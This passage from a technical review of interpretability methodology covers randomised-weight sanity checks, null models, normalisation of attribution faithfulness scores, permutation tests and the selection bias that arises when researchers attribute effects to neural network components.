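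The order of randomisation also matters. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still filter the image. If they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank at each of these stages. Binder and colleagues randomised ResNet-34 one layer at a time and found that the class scores remained correlated with the originals, because connections that skip the layer still carried the signal. A faithful map should therefore change little.

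This argument applies to partly randomised networks. It doesn't explain why the attributions from guided backpropagation hardly changed even after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, although Yona and Greenfeld's point about the task might explain it.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation outperformed plain gradients in an occlusion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. This is weak evidence for guided backpropagation because blurring changes an image most at its edges, so any method that finds edges may score well.

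Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other replaces similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random, which also avoids the partly randomised stages. Neither changes the task, so Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies.

### Why passing is not enough

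Perturbation methods generally pass the weight check. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) tested scores that come from removing input features, including occlusion and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features). As they randomised the weights of a network that predicts wine quality, these scores diverged from the originals faster than integrated gradients did.

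They also proved a limit on how much such scores can differ between two networks. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, so if the networks' outputs never differ by more than *ε*, their scores for a feature differ by at most 2*ε*. For *d* features, the Euclidean distance between the two lists of scores is at most 2*ε*√*d*. Networks that compute the same function therefore get the same scores, however different their weights. Binder and colleagues ask for this behaviour when randomising a layer leaves the output almost unchanged.

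A raw effect passes the randomisation check whether it reflects importance or fragility, since both depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes the low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model.

A stronger test needs a network whose workings are known. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li et al., 2023) sets the weights of such a network by hand, so that it counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common one. Training a network on artificial data would not have guaranteed this knowledge. In one example, a trained network reached 100 percent accuracy using only the objects at the edge of the image, although its designers had intended it to use the central ones too.

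Attribution methods disagreed even on the hand-built network. Zhang and colleagues also added channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, and showed that these channels make the usual perturbation tests of attribution maps unreliable. They note that a method that fails on this network isn't faithful in general, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, applies the same idea to neural networks. A "dead salmon" is an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

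The paper's demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5 percent threshold. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, which multiple testing does not explain. Random layers can pass on information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" reveal its sentiment.

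The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail, all of which have occurred in perturbation studies:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, seed or settings | A researcher estimates a content effect from a single shuffle |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No small circuit reproduces the model's output |
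| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two redundant pathways is enough for the task |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | A researcher reports a raw effect as importance |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparison with suitable nulls can expose much of the mismatch. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem. In its example, two nodes *A* and *B* both copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only *A*, only *B* or both reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable. Setting *A* to 1 while *X* is 0 rules out the circuit with only *B*, which predicts 0 when the output is 1. Setting *B* to 1 instead rules out the circuit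 with only *A*, so only the circuit with both remains. Comparison with a random network could not have settled this, because the ambiguity lies in the network under study.

### Choosing how much to randomise

Randomising everything sets a low bar. The paper therefore recommends a range of nulls that keep different parts of the trained network. Each suits a different question:

| Null | What it preserves | Question it can answer |
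|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
| Blocks random, token vectors trained | What the token vectors contain | Did the blocks add anything to the token vectors? |
| One block reinitialised | Everything learned in other blocks | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | All the information, in different coordinates | Is the finding specific to individual neurons? |
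| Partly trained network | Everything learned up to that point | Did the finding appear before the ability it is meant to explain? |

The paper used the first two nulls on probes, with 100 random networks in each comparison. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on random networks. Layers where probes did no better may still contain the information, but probes find about as much of it in untrained networks, so their accuracy on those layers is not evidence of a learned computation.

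The third experiment used Pythia-160M and probes that predict a place's location from its name. The trained token vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Passing them through random blocks lowered the figure to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained blocks did reliably better by the final layers. Comparing the probes with guessing would have meant attributing to the blocks everything the token vectors already contained.

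Rotating a network's activations is a narrower test than randomising its weights, because it only checks whether the original axes, the individual units, are special. *Network Dissection* (2017) rotated the activations of 256 units in an image classifier, which preserves their power to separate classes, and found that fewer units matched a recognisable concept, so the original axes were special. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found the same drop in a standard ResNet-50, but not in two similar networks without an activation function where the rotation was applied. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units a role that rotated mixtures of them lack. Rotation is of little use for testing linear probes, which can read a rotated state as easily as the original.

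Reinitialising one block comes closest to an ablation. The new block adds an unrelated vector to the residual stream, so this comparison needs a size-matched null too.

### Autoencoders and circuits for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with randomized weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored nearly as well as features from the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest model. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and scores fell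 to about chance.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A description such as "the word *river*" is easy to write and check, so simple features can score as highly as abstract ones. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained networks, but they argue that a high average score doesn't establish it.

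Searches for mechanisms can also succeed on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. It also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues about causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that behave like its variables under intervention. If the researcher allows a flexible enough mapping between the two, random networks can appear to implement the algorithm. Comparing a circuit with random circuits inside the same trained network wouldn't reveal this problem, because a circuit found by the same method in a random network might also outperform random circuits there.

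### Real structure and different scales

An explanation of a random network may also be correct. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random convolutional filter followed by ReLU. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, so an accurate gradient map looks like an edge detector's output. Similarly, if an input is a mixture *Dz* of a few active features *z*, a random matrix *W* turns it into *WDz*, still a mixture of the same few features. Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder may accurately capture this inherited structure, in which case the error would be to present it as something the network had learned.

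Comparing raw effects is riskier, because trained and random networks may respond to perturbations on different scales. An untrained language model or classifier does little better than guessing, so an ablation can't make its performance much worse. For this reason, Heap and colleagues note that measuring how well an autoencoder preserves a model's loss makes sense only for trained models. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights can also make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients.

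The randomisation method also matters. When Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, the autoencoder results were closer to those for the trained model than when they used Pythia's original starting weights. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights.

Suppose that removing a component changes a logit difference by 1.0 in a trained network and by 0.01 in a random one. If unrelated changes of the same size also move the logit difference by 1.0 and 0.01, removing the component has no more effect than an unrelated change in either network. The hundredfold difference then reflects the trained network's greater fragility, not the component's importance. A fair comparison therefore needs a size-matched null in each network.

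## Normalising effects and testing them statistically

The size of the response to a perturbation varies across networks, inputs and points in time, so researchers often rescale effects before comparing them. They then test whether an effect exceeds what unrelated perturbations would produce. A trivial effect can look large if the scale is poorly chosen, and a poor test can make a chance result look reliable.

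### Scores for explanations of text classifiers

An attribution method for a text classifier ranks words by their supposed importance, and researchers check the ranking by removing words. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text *x*, and let *R* be the highest-ranked words. Two scores are standard:

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)),

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)).

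Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction suffers without the words. Sufficiency is high if the words alone are enough to maintain it.

The range these scores can reach depends on the model. Suppose one classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on a review, 0.50 on an empty text and 0.65 on the review without its top words. A second classifier gives "positive" a high probability whatever the text, with 0.95 on the review, 0.90 on an empty text and 0.92 on the review without its top words. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 for the first classifier and 0.03 for the second.

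Carton and colleagues (2020) corrected for this by using an empty input as a reference. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, give the formulas. With *D*₀ = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(empty)), they amount to

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / *D*₀,

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)) / *D*₀.

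The two classifiers now score 0.67 and 0.60. But if the biased classifier gave 0.94 on an empty text, *D*₀ would be 0.01, and a change of 0.01 in a single probability could change the score by 1.

The range also depends on how many features a model uses and how it combines them. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the drop in output over every number of removed features:

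AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the first *i* features in the ranking)].

They compare two linear models with four features. Both output 1 when all the features are present and 0 when none are. The correct ranking is obvious from the weights, yet it scores differently in the two models:

| | Model with spread-out weights | Model with concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |
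| AOPC of the correct ranking | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the drop to an empty input | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Divided by the average for random rankings (0.625) | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| Rescaled between the worst and best ranking | 1 | 1 |

Neither the empty input nor a random ranking removes the difference. Interactions between features can widen it. Every ranking scores between 0.65 and 0.925 in a model that needs both features of each pair, but between 0.325 and 0.6 in a model that needs only one, so the best ranking in the second model scores below the worst in the first.

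Edin and colleagues therefore find the highest and lowest attainable AOPC for each model and input, and compute

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Finding the exact limits means trying all *N*! orders, which is feasible only for short texts. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits by extending only the most promising orders, one word at a time. Keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, but news articles required 1,000.

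On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest attainable score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely:

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
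|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often reordered the models but mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a model. For one model and one input, it subtracts a constant and divides by a positive number, so it can't change the order of the methods. Their order can change only when the experimenter averages over inputs, because normalisation gives the inputs different weights.

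This casts doubt on model comparisons that lack such a correction. Zhao and Aletras divided their scores by those of random rankings and obtained a comprehensiveness of 1.51 for a French model and 1.06 for a multilingual one. They concluded that explanations tend to be less faithful for larger multilingual models. But the linear models show that equally correct rankings can differ on this scale. The multilingual model may simply spread its decision over more words.

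Normalised AOPC does not protect against fragility, because the search for the best ranking uses the same masked texts as the score. If masking a word disrupts the classifier regardless of what the word means, the best ranking will put that word near the top.

### Difference, ratio and z-score

For internal components, the usual reference is a set of null effects with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. An experimenter can subtract the mean from the raw effect *E*, divide by it, or compute a z-score, (*E* − *m*)/*s*. These invented cases show how each can mislead:

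| | Fragile place | Quiet place | Place with uniform null effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Null mean | 8 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Null standard deviation | 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Difference | **2** | 0.019 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | **20** | 1.25 |
| z-score | 1 | 0.95 | **20** |

The difference is largest at the fragile place, although about one unrelated perturbation in six would do at least as much damage there if the null effects are normally distributed. The ratio is largest at the quiet place, where both effects are negligible and a null mean of −0.001 would change the ratio from 20 to −20. The z-score is largest at the place where the null effects hardly vary, although the real effect there is only a quarter larger than the mean null effect.

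A z-score of 36 arose in this way in work by Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Xu zeroed groups of heads that tend to be active together and compared the rise in loss with the rise from five random groups. The results for OLMo 1B were:

| Text | Rise in loss, chosen heads | Rise in loss, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) | Difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
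| Natural | 1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.043 | 1.56 | 36.4 |
| Artificial repeated sequences | 1.85 | 0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.8 |

The z-scores differ by a factor of 20, although the differences they are computed from are similar. Xu warns against treating the z-score of 36 as evidence of the strongest effect. Five draws also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the null effects are normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which would put the z-score between about 13 and 61.

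The choice of output measure can matter just as much. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B, the z-score was 1.95 for the loss but −52.5 for the logit of the right token. The loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, minus the right token's logit. That logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by about 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore a shift that competing tokens shared, and such a shift changes no probabilities. This explains most of the gap more simply than redundant later pathways keeping the loss stable, as Xu suggests. Accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, so the heads had some effect on predictions, but the z-score of −52.5 greatly exaggerates it.

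### When the denominator is close to zero

An August 2026 study, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, shows how a ratio can break down. Lee and colleagues looked for circuits behind three scores that rate how useful an example is for training a model. They removed 250 connections at a time and measured how far this closed the gap *G* between high-scoring and low-scoring examples:

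gap reduction = 1 − |*G* after removal| / |*G* before removal|.

For two of the scores, removing the circuits closed at least 98 percent of the gap, while removing random connections closed 16 to 27 percent. The third score, GradAlign, measures whether an example would push the model's weights in the same direction as a validation set would. The corresponding figures for GradAlign were −23.7 percent for one circuit, 19.9 percent for another and −61.9 percent for random connections.

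The original gap for GradAlign was only 0.00485. The percentages imply gaps of about 0.006, 0.004 and 0.008 after removal, so tiny absolute differences produced a spread of more than 80 percentage points. Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and reported two steadier measures. Removing the circuits changed the examples' scores by 0.133 and 0.108 on average, compared with 0.003 for random connections. The correlation between scores before and after removal was close to zero for the circuits and 0.92 for random connections.

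These measures show that removing the circuits scrambles the scores, but they do not establish the original claim that the circuits produce the distinction between high and low scores. The control is also lenient, because 250 connections drawn at random from about 85,000 may have almost no combined effect.

Averaging many ratios creates the same risk on a smaller scale. Suppose a patch restores 2 points of a 4-point logit difference on one prompt, and 0.05 points of a 0.01-point difference on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 5, and their average is 2.75. Dividing the total restored by the total available gives 2.05/4.01, or 0.51, which describes the patch much better.

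Some papers clip each ratio to between 0 and 1, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) does for patching. Clipping prevents extreme values but introduces a bias. If a useless patch gives ratios of −1 and +1 equally often, clipping turns each −1 into 0, so the average rises from 0 to 0.5 and the patch appears to restore half of the behaviour. Researchers can instead set a minimum denominator before seeing the results and report how many cases it excludes.

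### Averaging over fragile and quiet moments

An average of differences can depend almost entirely on a few fragile tokens. For example, suppose that at 98 of 100 tokens, removing a component has an effect of 0.10 and the null has an effect of 0.02. At each of the other two, the component's effect is 4 and the null's is 8. The average difference is (98 × 0.08 − 2 × 4)/100, or about −0.002, so two tokens have cancelled a fivefold effect at all the others. Averaging ratios has the opposite weakness, since tokens where the null effect is close to zero can dominate. A median, or a separate result for each group of tokens, would reveal both problems.

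Stratifying by logit margin is most useful for comparing components that act at different tokens. In Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's main experiment, meaningless pushes changed the text in 11.8 percent of runs at narrow margins and never at wide ones. Suppose two components both have these effects, but one acts at narrow margins 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Overall, they would change the text in 9.4 and 2.4 percent of cases, even though their effects within each margin group would be identical.

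The experimenter should take the margin from the unperturbed run, because the perturbation changes it. If every real perturbation is paired with its own null at the same token, the pairing already controls for average fragility, and stratifying mainly shows where the remaining effect occurs.

Xu's results for OLMoE, a language model that routes each token through a few of many expert blocks, show what stratifying can reveal. Xu found a group of 22 heads by analysing texts with similar routing. If the heads were useful for those texts, removing them should have raised the loss there, but it lowered the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others. Xu takes the larger improvement on the other texts as further evidence against the group. However, their loss was also higher before the heads were removed (7.65 compared with 4.20), so it fell by 16 percent, compared with 15 percent for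 the texts with similar routing. The fall in loss on the similarly routed texts is solid evidence against the proposed role, but the difference between the two sets depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or relative terms.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the null distribution. If *n* of *N* null effects are at least as large as the real one,

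*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

The added 1 counts the real effect as one of the *N* + 1 results. If the real perturbation is no different from the controls, each result is equally likely to be the largest, so the real one has a 1/(*N* + 1) probability of being the largest, not zero. The number of draws therefore limits how strong the evidence can be. It also limits how many components an experimenter can test, because the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests.

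| Null draws | Smallest possible *p* | Most components testable at 5% after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | None |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 25 |

Xu reports the probability that a control matches the chosen heads as 0/5, but the *p*-value is (0 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.17. For the steering vectors that Raj compared with 20 controls of each kind, no comparison could give a *p*-value below 0.048. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads separately at the 5 percent level would take 2,879 draws per head with Bonferroni's correction. Without correction, about seven of the 144 would pass by chance. Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*K* for *K* tests, the next with 0.05/(*K* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.

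The test also requires exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis, swapping the labels "real" and "control" would not change the joint distribution of the results. Shuffling may violate this, because a shuffled perturbation can differ from the real one in more than its content. In that case, a low *p*-value doesn't establish a content effect.

Treating repeated measurements as independent causes a related problem. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health data from wearable sensors, with 8 to 30 records per person and no real effect. A test that treated every record as independent gave false positives in 70 to 80 percent of simulations, instead of the intended 5 percent, and adding more people did not lower the rate. Permuting labels by person reduced it to between 2.5 and 10 percent. Tokens from one text resemble each other, much as records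 from one person do, so an experimenter who wants to generalise to new texts should permute or resample whole texts.

### Choosing a component for its large effect

Researchers often test a component because it had the largest effect in a search, but the largest of many estimates can be sizeable even when all of them are noise. *The random analyst* (2026) calculates that the largest of 2,981 pure-noise estimates with a standard deviation of 0.100 averages about 0.354, and that this maximum has a standard deviation of only about 0.033. If the analyst always looks for effects in the same direction, repeating the whole search on new data would therefore give a similar maximum each time, and the effect would appear to replicate.

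The null distribution therefore has to include the search. In Alve's simulations, an analyst chose the best of eight prediction methods. When Alve permuted the labels only after this choice, the test gave false positives 24 percent of the time. Repeating the choice for every permutation reduced this to 4 percent. Both rates are rough, since each comes from only 25 to 30 simulations. With a single candidate method, the two procedures agreed exactly, as they should.

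In October 2026, Li, Khargonekar and Shen applied this idea to attention heads in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, some B and the rest C, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Their algorithm shortlisted 192 of the 384 heads, kept 48 after testing heads individually, and then built a set of up to 12, one head at a time. With the symbols in random order, removing about seven chosen heads eliminated 87 percent of the shift, while removing random sets of heads from the same layers eliminated 7 percent.

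For the selection-matched null, Li and colleagues paired each 50-B prompt with a 150-B prompt, swapped the two labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, and repeated the entire search and evaluation. They used an unnormalised statistic because swapping brings the average shift close to zero, which would make a ratio unstable. None of the 99 repetitions reached the real result of 2.69, so *p* was 0.01, the smallest value possible. They could not run the test for three other symbol orders because every pair of prompts was identical, which left nothing independent to swap.

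This null is easier to reject than it appears. The statistic can't exceed the size of the shift, and swapping labels removes most of that shift. If 96 pairs each differ by about 3.2, as in the main experiment, the average after swapping would typically be around 0.3, far too small for any set of heads to reach 2.69. The test therefore rules out chance as the source of the whole result, but it can't show that the chosen heads matter more than others. The comparison with random sets from the same layers does test this, but without repeating the search. A stricter control would keep the labels and run the same search on random pools of heads.

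Another solution is to test the chosen heads on new material. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using only symbols, then removed them while the model read 16 written reports and judged which of two states was supported by more of the reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. Noise in the original search can't explain this difference, although the heads may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh evidence.

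### Showing that an effect is negligible

Failing to find an effect is different from showing that it is negligible. Suppose two experiments each estimate a content effect of 0.02 points, with 90 percent intervals from −0.50 to 0.54 and from −0.03 to 0.07. Neither finds a reliable effect. If the experimenter decided in advance that anything within 0.10 points of zero is negligible, only the narrower interval establishes equivalence, because it lies entirely within that margin. Kousar and Zia's average for MambaVision-T passes this test. Shi and colleagues' circuit tests don't establish equivalence in this sense, because passing them means only that the data revealed no defect.

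An interval is also too narrow if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. Asiaee proposes confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends on either side of the average by

*b*ₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n* ), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²).

Here *n* is the number of measurements so far and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 5 percent. The values δₙ sum to δ over all *n*, so the risk that at least one interval in the sequence misses the true value is at most δ. After 2,000 measurements, *b*ₙ is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval whose sample size was fixed in advance. Correcting for 144 components raises *b*ₙ only to 0.078. A more elaborate version, which narrows the interval when variance is low, reduced the half-width to about 0.005 in Asiaee's tests of circuits for the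 indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

A narrow interval can establish a difference and equivalence at the same time. Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying a small image classifier and found a difference of 0.033 in how well they matched the original. The simple sequence gave a half-width of 0.067, which is too wide to establish either. The better one gave 0.016, so the difference lies between 0.017 and 0.049. This shows a real difference, but one that is negligible if the equivalence margin was set at 0.05 beforehand.

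These guarantees apply only to the chosen score and interventions. One simplified classifier matched the original 99 percent of the time when Asiaee exchanged a tenth of its internal values between images, but exchanging half lowered this to 69 percent. Similarly, a confidence sequence for a raw effect precisely estimates a quantity that still mixes importance with fragility. Computing the sequence for the paired difference between real and null effects would address this.

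### What "irrelevant" means

Any test of importance needs a definition of having none. Raskutti and colleagues call this null importance and treat it as a choice among several conditions:

| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional, everywhere | The output never depends on it, whatever the input |
| Functional, at one input | The output's derivative with respect to it is zero there |
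| Marginal | It is statistically independent of the outcome |
| Conditional | It adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known |
| Causal | Setting it to different values leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged |

The statistical senses can differ from the functional ones. A lending model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity does not functionally depend on it, but its decisions may still correlate with ethnicity through the applicant's address.

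A size-matched null adds another sense of relevance, in which a component is relevant only if removing it has more effect than unrelated changes of the same size. Block L2B4 is relevant in the functional sense, but the size-matched test did not show that it is relevant in this one.

Raskutti and colleagues also distinguish the null hypothesis a method is meant to test from the one that a score of zero identifies. For example, an experimenter may want to test whether the output ever depends on the component, but an average effect of zero can come from large effects that cancel. Repeating the measurement doesn't solve this, because a score can be stable and still measure the wrong kind of relevance.

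### What researchers disclose about their assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (May 2026) audited ten interpretability papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. The papers covered circuits and activation patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing.

| What the audit looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section dedicated to the assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
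| A test that could show an assumption to be false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Use of a performance measure as causal evidence without stating the assumptions it needs | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Only two papers clearly separated performance measures from assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods. The others often left unstated their assumption that an ablation had removed a concept completely.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are in the field. Two people then coded 30 papers for Lin and Liu and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

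Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. Authors would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or sensitivity analysis for each core assumption, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For an ablation with a size-matched null, one assumption to list is that the real and control perturbations differ only in the property under test. Second controls such as sign flips and covariance-matched directions can each test part of this assumption.
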